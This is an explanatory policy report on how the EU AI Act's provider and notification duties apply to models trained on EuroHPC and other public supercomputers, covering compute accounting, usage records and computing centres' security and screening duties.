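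EU bodies can be providers too. A recital of the Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, extends the rules to EU institutions and agencies that provide AI systems. If EuroHPC JU released a model under its own name, it would struggle to argue that its public status exempted it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, does not appear to change the definition of a provider. It does change the definition of a safety component and adds definitions for small and mid-sized companies.

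### A university posts its weights online

Suppose a university research group trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on JUPITER and uploads the weights to a public repository for free download. If the Act applies, the provider is probably the university, because a research group is rarely a separate legal entity.

The European Commission lists a first upload to a public repository among its examples of placing a model on the market, with no exception for universities. However, it says these examples should be read together with the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules. The 2022 edition describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. A non-profit organisation can operate in such a context, depending on how regularly it supplies the product, the type of product and its intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count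 as commercial activity.

There are good arguments that the university's upload is covered. Under the Act, supply can be commercial even if it is free. The documentation exemption for open-source models also excludes models with systemic risk, so the legislators must have expected the law to apply to some free releases. Recital 112 describes early notification as especially important for open-source models, because safety measures are harder to apply after release. That concern applies whether a company or a university posts the weights.

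None of this proves that academic releases are covered. The open-source rules would still have a purpose if they applied only to companies, since some companies, such as Meta and Mistral, give weights away as part of their business.

The opposite reading relies on the word "commercial", which must exclude something. Under recital 109, people who develop or use models for "non-professional or scientific research purposes" should not have to comply, though they are encouraged to do so voluntarily. The Commission also leaves research-only academic models out of its reference examples, which supports this reading.

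A university might also rely on Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, interprets this to mean that a model with any second purpose does not qualify. He adds that recital 109 cannot exempt a model that fails this test, because under EU case law a recital cannot override an article. He also cites Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023, before the Act was final, that the research exemption probably ends when a developer releases a system publicly.

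That last argument is hard to rebut for an ordinary open release, since the university cannot know what people will do with the weights. The argument would be weaker if the licence allowed only research. But the Commission does not accept a research-only licence as free and open-source, so for a model below 10^25 FLOP, the university would also lose the documentation exemption for open models if the research argument failed.

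A one-off upload of an experimental model, under a research-only licence and with no company involved, could reasonably be considered non-commercial. Few public models above 10^25 FLOP are likely to fit this description, because their funders usually want companies to use them and their developers will probably keep publishing new versions. Under the Blue Guide's criteria, that looks like a business-related context. The Court of Justice could disagree with the Commission, but a university planning to release a model above 10^25 FLOP should expect to be the provider.

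The university would then have to notify the Commission. Its legal department could handle that, but the university probably has no team to test the model for dangerous abilities or respond to a security breach. Free machine time from EuroHPC JU does not include funding for either task.

### A consortium with a Horizon Europe grant

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme, awards many of its grants to consortia of universities, companies and institutes. When such a consortium places a model on the market, the European Commission says the coordinator is usually the provider. The consortium itself might be the provider instead, and the Commission would decide case by case.

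Every consortium with a Horizon Europe grant has a coordinator, whose role is mostly administrative. Under the programme's standard grant agreement, the coordinator communicates with the funding body, submits reports and distributes the money. The partners share responsibility for carrying out the project and own the results they produce, jointly if their contributions cannot be separated. The standard agreement does not appear to identify the provider under the AI Act. The Commission could therefore treat the coordinator as the provider even if it had done little of the training.

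Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, which receives EU money through a different programme. If the university published a model under its own name, it would clearly be the provider. If the model appeared only under the project's name, the Commission would have to choose between the university and the consortium. The university would be the more practical choice, because a consortium without legal personality has no assets of its own to pay a fine.

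The provider is easier to identify for EUROPA, the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. It is probably Domyn, EUROPA's leader, unless the partners release the model under another member's name. As a company that builds AI models, Domyn should also find it easier to pay for compliance than a university would.

Partners can avoid much of the uncertainty by settling these matters in their consortium agreement, the private contract between them:

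- which partner will release the model, and under what name
- who will estimate the training compute and notify the Commission
- who will control the weights
- who will pay for testing, security and incident reports after the grant ends

A research grant typically lasts three or four years, while the duties for a systemic-risk model continue throughout its lifecycle. A coordinator could still be responsible for the model after its project staff have moved to other jobs.

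The partners can also agree to share the costs or compensate the coordinator for a fine, but their contract cannot override the facts about who the provider is. If one partner uploaded the weights early under its own name, the Commission could treat that partner as the provider despite the agreement.

The coordinator should normally make the notification, but it will need help from other partners. The partner that ran the training probably has the logs, and another may have the safety researchers. To leave time to collect this information before the two-week deadline, the partner that manages the training run should tell the coordinator as soon as the planned compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

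### A start-up on an AI Factory

A start-up that trains a model with free computing time from an AI Factory and releases it under its own brand is the provider. Its activity is commercial, even if it gives the weights away to attract customers. Advice from the AI Factory's engineers does not make the factory the provider.

Even if the start-up does not publish the weights, the European Commission counts the model as placed on the market when the start-up offers it through a programming interface, or inside a chatbot or mobile app. The start-up would have to notify the Commission and pay for the safety work itself.

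The legislators wanted the rules to reflect a provider's size and give small companies simpler ways to comply. The European Union extended several of the Act's concessions to somewhat larger companies in 2026. However, a small company with a systemic-risk model still has to test and protect it. Free GPU-hours could let the company train a model it could not otherwise afford, but could also leave it with safety costs that no public programme covers.

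A start-up can become the provider of a model it did not train if a foreign developer has clearly ruled out the model's use in the EU and the start-up builds it into a product it sells there. If the original training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the start-up would have to notify the Commission about a training run it knew little about. It should therefore check the model's licence before applying for machine time.

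### A ministry commissions a national model

If a ministry pays a university or company to train a language model that works well in the national language, then releases it under the government's name, the ministry is the provider and must notify the Commission. If the contractor releases the model under its own name, the contractor is the provider.

Spain's ALIA models fall between the two. The government launched the programme, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained and published the models. The centre is more likely to be the provider because its name is on the release, though a Spanish ministry could become the provider of a future model by publishing it first.

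A ministry might argue that running public services is not a commercial activity. The definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities, so a blanket exemption is implausible, but the separate requirement for commercial supply still applies. A free model offered to companies would be much harder to defend as non-commercial than one shared only with other government departments.

A ministry that trains a model may be its provider even if it never shares the model. The European Commission says that a developer places a model on the market by using it for internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU, which could include a ministry using its own model to assess benefit claims.

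Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who builds them, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. Under Recital 24, in the Council of the European Union's copy, a system that serves both the army and a civilian authority is within the Act, although its military use remains excluded. Police work is not an excluded purpose.

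This wording concerns AI systems, so it applies less directly to general-purpose models. Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security more generally. A defence ministry that trained a model solely for its own armed forces would almost certainly not have to notify anyone. A national model for schools, hospitals and the army would not be exempt, even though some of its users are military.

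Ministries generally have the money to comply, but the contractor is likely to have the expertise. The contract should require the contractor to provide the compute estimate and training records, carry out the tests, and remain available after release. Otherwise the ministry could be legally responsible for a model that it doesn't have the staff to evaluate.

### A company rents time on a Gigafactory

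A company that rents commercial capacity on a Gigafactory and releases its own model is the provider, regardless of the public money in the project. Neither the Gigafactory's owners nor the governments that buy other time on the machine would be providers of that model.

The company's nationality doesn't matter either, since the European Commission notes that the Act applies to providers wherever they are based. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a systemic-risk model on the EU market. The company itself must also notify the Commission. The provider is probably better able to comply in this case than in the other five, because a company that can rent millions of GPU-hours should be able to afford safety staff.

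The Gigafactory operator could become a provider through the finished AI services it has to offer. If it trained a model for these services and supplied it to public administrations under its own name, it would be the provider. If it only hosted an open model that another developer had already released in the EU, that developer would remain the provider.

### A model kept for internal research

A university that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP purely to study it probably has no provider duties, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Nobody would then have to notify the Commission.

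The exclusion ends if the university later releases the model. Under recital 25, developers must comply when their research leads to a model on the market. A group that intends a release from the start should therefore notify before training, as the Commission asks in its guidelines. A group that only wants to keep the option open is in a more awkward position and would do well to contact the AI Office early.

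Research can also be hard to tell from ordinary use. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined this question mainly for AI companies that use their best models in-house. One argument against applying the Act to such use is that it covers AI systems once they are put into service, but models only once they are placed on the market. Pistillo replies that developers usually need to build a model into a larger system to make it useful. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes a developer's own use.

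On this view, Article 2(6) protects only models trained specifically for scientific research and used for nothing else. Pistillo calls the question open, and his paper is a preprint that had not yet been reviewed. Another sentence in recital 97 also complicates his argument, because it excludes purely internal processes that are not essential for serving third parties and do not affect people's rights.

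The distinction might apply to a university as follows. A model that one team trains to study how language models learn would be outside the Act, while a model the university used to screen student applications would probably be covered, because admission decisions affect people's rights. A general assistant for staff is harder to classify. Recital 97 would support excluding it if employees used it only to draft internal documents, but less so if they used it to deliver courses.

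Sharing the weights with another university is also a grey area. It is a form of supply, but two universities running a joint experiment without payment are hardly doing business with each other. A written agreement limiting the model to the experiment would help show that they are not.

### Building on somebody else's weights

Few public projects need to train a model from scratch. Training an open model further, for example on texts in a smaller European language, is much cheaper. The European Commission regards the group that does this as the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the new training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

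The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. A fixed limit would have made it easier to become the provider of a large model than of a small one. If the original developer continues the training, or somebody else does so on its behalf, the threshold does not apply and the developer remains the provider.

The compute used to train the existing weights also counts towards the 10^25 FLOP total, which determines whether the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The one-third rule is a separate test of whether the outsider is a provider.

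Under the two rules, an outside group could push a model above the systemic-risk threshold without becoming its provider. The largest Apertus model used about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training. Adding 2.2 × 10^24 would bring the total to 10^25, but a group would have to add a third of the original compute, or 2.6 × 10^24, to become the provider. The table also shows the results for Llama 3 405B, which is already above the threshold at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

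| Original model | Compute added by an outside group | Share of the original | New total | Position of the outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2 × 10^24 | 26% | 9.8 × 10^24 | Not a provider |
| Apertus | 2.4 × 10^24 | 31% | 1.02 × 10^25 | Not a provider, although the total exceeds 10^25 |
| Apertus | 3 × 10^24 | 38% | 1.08 × 10^25 | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
| Llama 3 405B | 1.2 × 10^25 | 32% | 5.0 × 10^25 | Not a provider |
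| Llama 3 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 | 34% | 5.1 × 10^25 | Provider of a systemic-risk model |

This gap can arise in a single step if the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. With a smaller model, it could arise over several small steps. If one group added 30% to the compute of a 6 × 10^24 FLOP model and another added 30% to the new total, the model would have used about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither group would have reached the one-third threshold.

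The Commission's one-third figure is only indicative, so in such a case it could still treat a modification as significant because it pushed a model over 10^25 FLOP. It could also designate the model as a systemic risk, though it would first have to identify a provider. The guidelines do not discuss this situation. A public group in this position would be wise to ask the AI Office before publishing anything.

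Developers don't always disclose how much compute they used to train a model. A modifier who doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 million H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. A very large EuroHPC allocation could provide that much compute.

For other general-purpose models, the substitute threshold is only 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 23,000 GPU-hours, less than half the 50,000 GPU-hours at which EuroHPC JU's Large Scale access begins. A start-up could therefore become a provider with a modest allocation if it chose a model whose developer had published too little to estimate its compute.

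The duties of a group that becomes the provider of a modified model depend on the original model. If the original was an ordinary model, the group has to document only its own changes, and its data summary and copyright policy need to cover only the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the group must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties, because the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. Under the guidelines, the original provider is not expected to foresee how such a large modification would change the risks.

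## Can a computing centre's usage records show that a threshold was crossed?

A computing centre's usage records can rarely show on their own that a threshold was crossed. They show how many chips a project reserved and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the computation it could have done there. If that limit is below the threshold, a model trained from scratch on that machine alone can't have crossed it. The records usually can't prove that a model did cross it, because they don't show how much of the chips' speed the project used or which jobs contributed to the final model.

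### What a centre records

Supercomputers use a job scheduler, a program that queues users' work and assigns it to nodes. Many centres use Slurm, which can log every job, and each step within a job, in a text file or a database, according to its *Accounting and Resource Limits*. The log includes start and end times and the nodes assigned, so the centre can work out each project's GPU-hours.

Some centres also monitor the chips themselves. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) studies Perlmutter, an American public supercomputer with 1,792 GPU nodes of four A100s each. Monitoring software reads every GPU's hardware counters every 10 seconds. These built-in meters measure, for example, energy use and how often the chip's matrix-multiplication units are active. The readings carry no job number, so the researchers matched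 them to Slurm's log by node and time, which gave them usable data on 75,703 jobs for March 2025.

A long training run appears in such a log as many separate jobs. Perlmutter stops jobs after 48 hours, so a 90-day run would be split into at least 45 jobs, and users normally choose the job names. An investigator would have to link the jobs by account, size and timing, or ask the team.

The larger gap comes from utilisation, because GPU-hours measure reserved time rather than work done. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) examined 7,399 jobs on a university cluster over ten days. In half of them, the GPUs' main processing units were active less than 5% of the time on average. A well-tuned training run would keep them far busier, but a project's total GPU-hours also include debugging and abandoned jobs. In the same study, 80% of jobs ran for a very different time from the one requested, so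 an investigator should use actual durations.

Detailed monitoring records take up little storage by a supercomputing centre's standards. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes readings taken every second on a large academic cluster and linked to Slurm jobs. A month of these readings took up 162 GB. However, some counters were unavailable on some types of GPU.

### From GPU-hours to limits

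An H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour at its 16-bit peak, so reaching 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million GPU-hours, and more at any realistic utilisation. Training in 8-bit arithmetic halves the GPU-hours needed. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as many GPU-hours as reaching 10^25.

| Chip and precision | GPU-hours to 10^25 FLOP at full speed | At 50% utilisation | At 25% utilisation |
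|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 8.9 million | 17.8 million | 35.6 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 2.8 million | 5.6 million | 11.2 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.4 million | 2.8 million | 5.6 million |
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 1.1 million | 2.2 million | 4.4 million |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 560,000 | 1.1 million | 2.2 million |

An investigator who doesn't know the numerical precision should assume the fastest one the developer could have used. On H100s, this means a project that used less than 1.4 million GPU-hours can't have trained a new model past 10^25 FLOP on that machine. A project that used more might have, but GPU-hours alone can't prove it, however many there are.

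The method can be checked against Model H, the European Commission's example of a billion-parameter model trained for 370,000 H100 GPU-hours. The Commission estimates that training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if the GPUs had run at full 8-bit speed throughout, the total would have been 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold.

An outsider who knew only that the largest Apertus model's main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, and assumed the 50% utilisation in the Commission's examples, would estimate 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would appear to have crossed the threshold, although the total given in *Apertus* is only two thirds of that level.

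*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses the Commission's hardware formula to calculate compute for each training stage. The large model took about 88,000 GPU-hours on Blackwell B200s and an estimated 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have given less than half that estimate. One stage supposedly ran at 85% utilisation, but this may be the share of time the chips were busy rather than the share of their peak speed. Even at full 16-bit speed, the same GPU-hours give only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the 10^25 threshold. However, the work began with continued pre-training of existing weights, and the compute used to train those weights also counts towards the threshold.

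Hardware counters can narrow the range. Cankur and colleagues estimate a chip's actual speed by multiplying its peak speed by the share of time in which the relevant arithmetic units were active. If the matrix units on H100s were active 35% of the time over 6 million GPU-hours, the project performed about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The investigator would still need to know which numerical precision the project used. The counters also record repeated calculations that the Commission lets developers leave out.

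### What counts towards the total

Under the European Commission's guidelines, only computation that directly updates the model's parameters counts for ordinary general-purpose models, including for the 10^23 FLOP test. The systemic-risk threshold uses the broader cumulative total of computation.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
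| Training behind merged, averaged or inherited weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

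Two jobs can look identical in a log even though only one of them counts under this table. If a team generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, but if it discards the whole batch as a failed experiment, it may count none. A trial run is likewise exempt if the team only learned from it, but counts if the team carried its weights into the final model.

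Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that such exclusions let developers hide much of their work. They would count recalculated results, discarded branches of development and teacher models. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which partly learned from a more capable model. Its widely quoted $6 million cost leaves out the training of that teacher model. They credited the Commission's draft with counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exempt these models.

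Casper and colleagues would be more lenient on inherited weights. They would usually exempt models that were already openly available, partly because records of how those models were made are often inconsistent. They suggest still counting a model that the same developer released shortly before, so that developers can't reset the count by publishing a half-finished model. The Commission's approach makes more sense for a threshold meant to track capability, since inherited weights make the new model more capable whoever trained them. But it may require a provider to estimate a number that the original developer never published.

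The 30% error that the Commission allows in estimates does not raise the threshold. A provider that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify, even though the true figure could be as low as 8.4 × 10^24.

### A worked ledger

Suppose a consortium training a model uses 11 million GPU-hours at two public centres. Centre A has H100s, and Centre B has older A100s. The model starts from the weights of the consortium's earlier model, which took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. All the training uses 16-bit arithmetic. All figures in this example are invented.

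| Where | Activity | Raw GPU-hours | Utilisation | FLOP counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre A | Small trial runs, weights discarded | 700,000 | Not needed | 0 |
| Centre A | Pre-training | 6 million | 40% | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Centre A | Evaluations | 300,000 | Not needed | 0 |
| Centre B | Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 2 million | 20% | 4.5 × 10^23 |
| Centre B | Fine-tuning | 1.5 million | 30% | 5.1 × 10^23 |
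| Centre B | Training a reward model | 500,000 | Not needed | 0 |
| Neither | Inherited weights | None | Not needed | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | **11 million** | | **1.1 × 10^25** |

The consortium can exclude 1.5 million GPU-hours. The remaining hours, plus the compute used to train the inherited weights, come to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take 30% (7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25). The consortium therefore has to notify the Commission.

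Neither centre could have worked this out. The counted work comes to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP at Centre A and less than 10^24 at Centre B. Together they account for only 9.5 × 10^24, because neither log includes the compute used to train the inherited weights. But the centres can't rule out a crossing from their logs either, since their raw GPU-hours would allow up to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed.

The answer also depends heavily on utilisation, which the scheduler doesn't record. If utilisation in pre-training were 35% instead of 40%, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. A modest amount of further training would push the total over, and so would counting the trial runs, which would add about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

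Public projects could make such ledgers much easier to check by giving each activity its own account at the centre, or at least a consistent job name. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised, auditable report in which the developer describes each activity, justifies any exemption and shows the calculation. A provider could add job numbers to each line of that report, and the centre could then confirm the GPU-hours without seeing the training data or the code.

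### How reliable the records are

A scheduler's log is good evidence of reserved time because the centre creates it as the jobs run, before anyone has reason to dispute the total. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how computing companies could help enforce AI rules, concludes that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data such as chip types and hours. Customers could change their programs to disguise patterns in power use or network traffic, but that would probably slow the work down.

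The computing centre is not always independent of the developer. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre helps lead Apertus, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Spain's ALIA models. Usage records are still useful in such cases because staff created them for routine accounting, but an investigator would be relying on a partner in the project.

The log is most useful as a check on the developer's own estimate, because the two together give the implied utilisation. If a developer declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP but had used 12 million H100 GPU-hours, the implied utilisation would be only 19%, compared with about 32% for the first Apertus run. The low figure could have an innocent explanation, such as many failed experiments, but the AI Office would have good reason to ask about it.

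For open models, outsiders can also estimate compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. Unlike most developers, Xu and colleagues published the training code, data recipes and intermediate versions of Apertus 1.5, so others can check much of the calculation without access to the centre's logs.

The main weakness of usage records is that work can be split between sites. A project can have allocations in several countries under different account names, and each centre has records only of its own part. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares deliberate splitting to breaking up a bank transfer to avoid a reporting limit. It recommends that computing providers report in a standard format and record how much computing power a customer had at any one time, as well as the total. A public project may split its work only because it won time on two machines, but this leaves the same gap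 in the records.

### Research on recognising training runs

Researchers have also tried to identify from outside what kind of work a job is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers that identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model designs an AI job used. It cautions that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, so real jobs would be more varied, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if mistakes lead to reports to a regulator. That rate would have meant almost 3,800 misclassified jobs on Perlmutter in March 2025. Excluding single-node jobs would remove 85% of the total, and a higher minimum size would remove most of the rest.

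In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using only measurements of the electricity drawn by one H200. An operator can't falsify these measurements as easily as the chip's own software readings. However, the method required a probe on the chip, and it identified the type of work but didn't measure how much computation went into a particular model.

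A single meter for a whole building is less informative. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models its reading as the sum of one dominant training run and many smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, some with a similar power pattern. The dominant run is especially hard to pick out at a public centre with hundreds of users, unless the centre has given most of the machine to one project.

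Energy use can still serve as a rough check. *Apertus* estimates that repeating the computation for its largest model would use about 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming each chip module draws 560 watts. At the same efficiency, 10^25 FLOP would take about 7.4 gigawatt-hours. Hardware counters are better evidence where they exist, because the estimate depends on the assumed power level and electricity use isn't proportional to useful computation.

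A centre could in principle verify a customer's total training compute without seeing confidential material. Some recent chips have a protected mode that lets a customer prove a fact about a job while keeping the code and data secret. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports early work on using this mode to verify training compute, but when the paper was written, nobody had fully validated such methods in real data centres.

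### Whether a centre can give its records to the AI Office

The AI Act does not appear to oblige a computing centre to send usage records to the AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission request information from a model's provider, and the Commission's other investigative powers also exist to enforce the provider's duties. If the centre is itself the provider, the Commission can ask it directly.

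Otherwise, the easiest way to get the records is through the developer. According to the manual for Slurm's reporting command, which Ubuntu publishes online, ordinary users normally see only their own jobs, while administrators see everyone's. The developer could therefore export much of the evidence itself or ask the centre for a confirmed copy covering the whole project.

The Act doesn't expressly authorise a centre to volunteer the records either. Companies that build on a model have a right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, but computing centres have no such right. A centre that wanted to report a suspicious run would have to check its agreement with the user. It would also have to check data protection law, since job logs identify individuals. The Commission must keep any information it obtains during an investigation confidential, but that does not release a centre from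 its own promises to users.

EuroHPC JU requires a Gigafactory's operator to store and process monitoring data only in the EU and to protect it from unauthorised access from outside. This keeps the evidence under European jurisdiction but does not give the AI Office a right to see it.

The Commission could use EuroHPC JU's award records, without any job logs, to identify which projects to ask about. A project awarded less than 1.4 million H100 GPU-hours can't train a model from scratch past 10^25 FLOP with that award. The list of larger awards should be short, but it would leave out time granted by national programmes, and projects that build on existing weights would need a separate check.

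The United States came closer to requiring computing companies to report large training runs. Under the 2023 executive order, since revoked, they were to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules. Domestic developers were to report their own runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all existing threshold rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

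*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a compromise in which customers declare what they are running, and the computing provider checks the declaration against its records and reports only serious mismatches to the regulator. Public centres could adopt this fairly easily, because applicants already have to explain what they want the machine time for. In the EU, the centres would probably need a clause in the access agreement that permits them to disclose this information to the regulator.

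## What must the computing centre itself do?

Under the AI Act, a centre that only supplies computing time has no duty to test or control the models its users train. Cybersecurity law and the centre's contracts create other duties, mostly about who uses the machine and how well the centre protects it. EuroHPC JU requires Gigafactory operators to screen every user, but its award criteria contain nothing on training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

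### Where the centre's duties come from

The Act's safety duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider. Article 3 lists the parties the Act regulates: providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Suppliers of computing time are not on the list. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and the companies that supply it with tools, services or components. The Act does not require such an agreement for the supply of computing for a general-purpose model. Nor does the Code of Practice, because its safety chapter is for developers of systemic-risk models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

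A centre that does more than supply computing time can have duties under the Act, most obviously if it releases its own model. If it builds a chatbot on someone else's model and offers the chatbot to the public, it has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, imposes the broadest outside duties. It covers most medium-sized and large companies that sell cloud or data centre services, so it would almost certainly cover a Gigafactory operator. The operator must manage its security risks, and its directors must approve the measures. After a significant incident, the operator must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A university computing centre is less certain to be covered, since member states may choose whether to apply the directive to educational institutions.

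### Screening Gigafactory users

EuroHPC JU's tender specifications open the Gigafactories to users worldwide but require the operator to screen all access requests. The screening requirement covers the whole machine, including any part that a cloud company rents and resells. These large tenants, called anchor customers, may otherwise run their share independently and can be exempt from the rules that keep data and operations under EU control.

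The operator will therefore need a contractual right to find out who a cloud company's customers are. It is unclear how far down the chain of customers the operator must look, because EuroHPC JU refers to "final end-users", which could literally include everyone who types a question into a hosted chatbot. The only practical reading seems to be that the operator must screen the organisations that rent chips.

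Screening for security and foreign influence might not identify a risky training run. A French company with European owners could rent enough chips to cross 10^25 FLOP without giving the operator any reason to object.

### The Public Governance Body

The operator needs approval from a Public Governance Body before it gives access to certain organisations from outside the EU. The rule applies if the access agreement might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. According to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of non-binding slides from June, the body consists of representatives of the European Commission and the countries that fund the site.

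The slides described a stricter system than the July tender, limiting access to users from "like-minded countries" and leaving approval of high-risk users to EuroHPC JU itself. In March, an industry group, the European AI Forum, had gone further in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), proposing prior approval for any capacity given to a non-EU organisation. The slides, the tender and the industry proposal all concern control over European infrastructure, and none mentions the danger a model might pose.

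The Public Governance Body also authorises major changes to a Gigafactory's ownership, finances or purpose, and regularly monitors the types of users and the operator's screening methods. It can suggest further measures to make sure users are eligible. It could suggest that operators ask about planned training compute, but that would stretch a power meant for checking eligibility.

### What EuroHPC JU rewards in a bid

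The award criteria include no training-compute threshold. Bidders don't earn points for detecting large training runs, reporting them or checking whether a customer has notified the Commission. Any duty to do any of this would have to come from the framework contract, which sets the general terms for hosting and operating the site. Bidders accept that contract when they submit a tender.

The EuroHPC JU specifications contain a general clause requiring consortia to comply with the AI Act when carrying out the project. This probably adds little where the operator only supplies computing time, because the Act gives it no model-safety duties in that role. The clause matters more for the finished AI services that the operator must also offer. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform goes further and promises that AI developed in the Gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety, security and ethics.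 For a customer's model, that promise depends on the customer meeting its own legal duties.

Security also has a small weight in the competition. User screening and cybersecurity share a criterion with matters such as user support. That criterion is worth 15 of the 100 technical points, which after weighting is at most 3 of the 100 points in the final score. The number of chips is worth up to 12.5 points and the price up to 25. A bidder can't neglect security altogether, because EuroHPC JU rejects any bid that scores below 9 out of 15 on that criterion. But above that minimum, more chips or a lower price can easily make up for weaker security.

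Bidders can also earn points for offering guardrails (software that filters a model's inputs and outputs) and tools for auditing compliance with the AI Act. These services are for public bodies and small companies that want to use AI safely, and offering them doesn't require the operator to inspect the models that other customers train.

### Rules on existing public machines

Users of EuroHPC supercomputers have traditionally had to work on civilian applications. Applicants describe their methods, software and any ethical issues, and outside reviewers assess the larger proposals. By contrast, EuroHPC JU expects the Gigafactories to support dual-use work, which has both civilian and military applications, but does not require them to handle classified information.

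The US Department of Energy's open-science centres generally give free computing time to teams that publish their results, while a company that wants to keep its results secret pays the full cost. Applicants typically declare whether a project involves proprietary or export-controlled information, and the laboratories vet foreign users before giving them accounts. Weapons research runs on separate, classified machines.

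These rules would catch a bomb simulation, but they are less useful for a language model, whose dangerous abilities may not be apparent until after training. However, a good application contains enough information to tell whether a model is likely to cross a compute threshold. If a team proposes a dense model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, a reviewer can work out that training would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

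### Protecting weights on someone else's machine

The provider of a systemic-risk model must protect the model and its infrastructure. This is hard on a shared machine, where the administrators work for the operator and the operator's staff can often read users' files.

A public user of a Gigafactory couldn't take over this work, because EuroHPC JU reserves system administration and control of privileged accounts for qualified staff of the hosting entity or the consortium's lead member. An anchor customer, however, may keep control of its own part of the machine, so a cloud company could have more control over the security of its weights than a university using public hours.

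EuroHPC JU roughly divides responsibility between anchor customers and the operator. Customers are responsible for the data in their own part of the machine, while the operator must prevent leaks and unauthorised access in the underlying infrastructure. These responsibilities are hard to separate in practice, because an intruder with an administrator's password could reach a customer's files through the operator's systems.

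Shared scientific machines are realistic targets. In May 2020, intruders used stolen login details to break into several European supercomputers, and centres including Jülich cut off outside access while they investigated. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes in 16-bit form, small enough to copy over a fast research network in minutes. The centre also has to protect every checkpoint and backup, because each contains another copy of the weights.

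The contract between the provider and the operator should therefore divide the work in detail. A reasonable division would be:

| Task | Operator | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Building and equipment | Controls entry and records visits | Checks that the protection suits the model |
| User accounts | Requires strong authentication | Decides who may join the project and removes leavers |
| Administrator access | Limits it and logs every use | Receives the logs for its own files |
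| Encryption | Supplies secure storage and tools | Holds the keys where possible |
| Checkpoints and backups | Tells the provider where all copies are | Decides which copies to keep |
| Security breaches | Alerts the provider within 24 hours | Reports serious incidents to the AI Office |
| End of the project | Deletes remaining copies and confirms it in writing | Moves the weights to a secure place first |

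The 24-hour alert would help the provider meet its five-day deadline under the Code of Practice. An operator covered by NIS2 already has to warn the national authorities within 24 hours, so alerting the provider at the same time would add little work.

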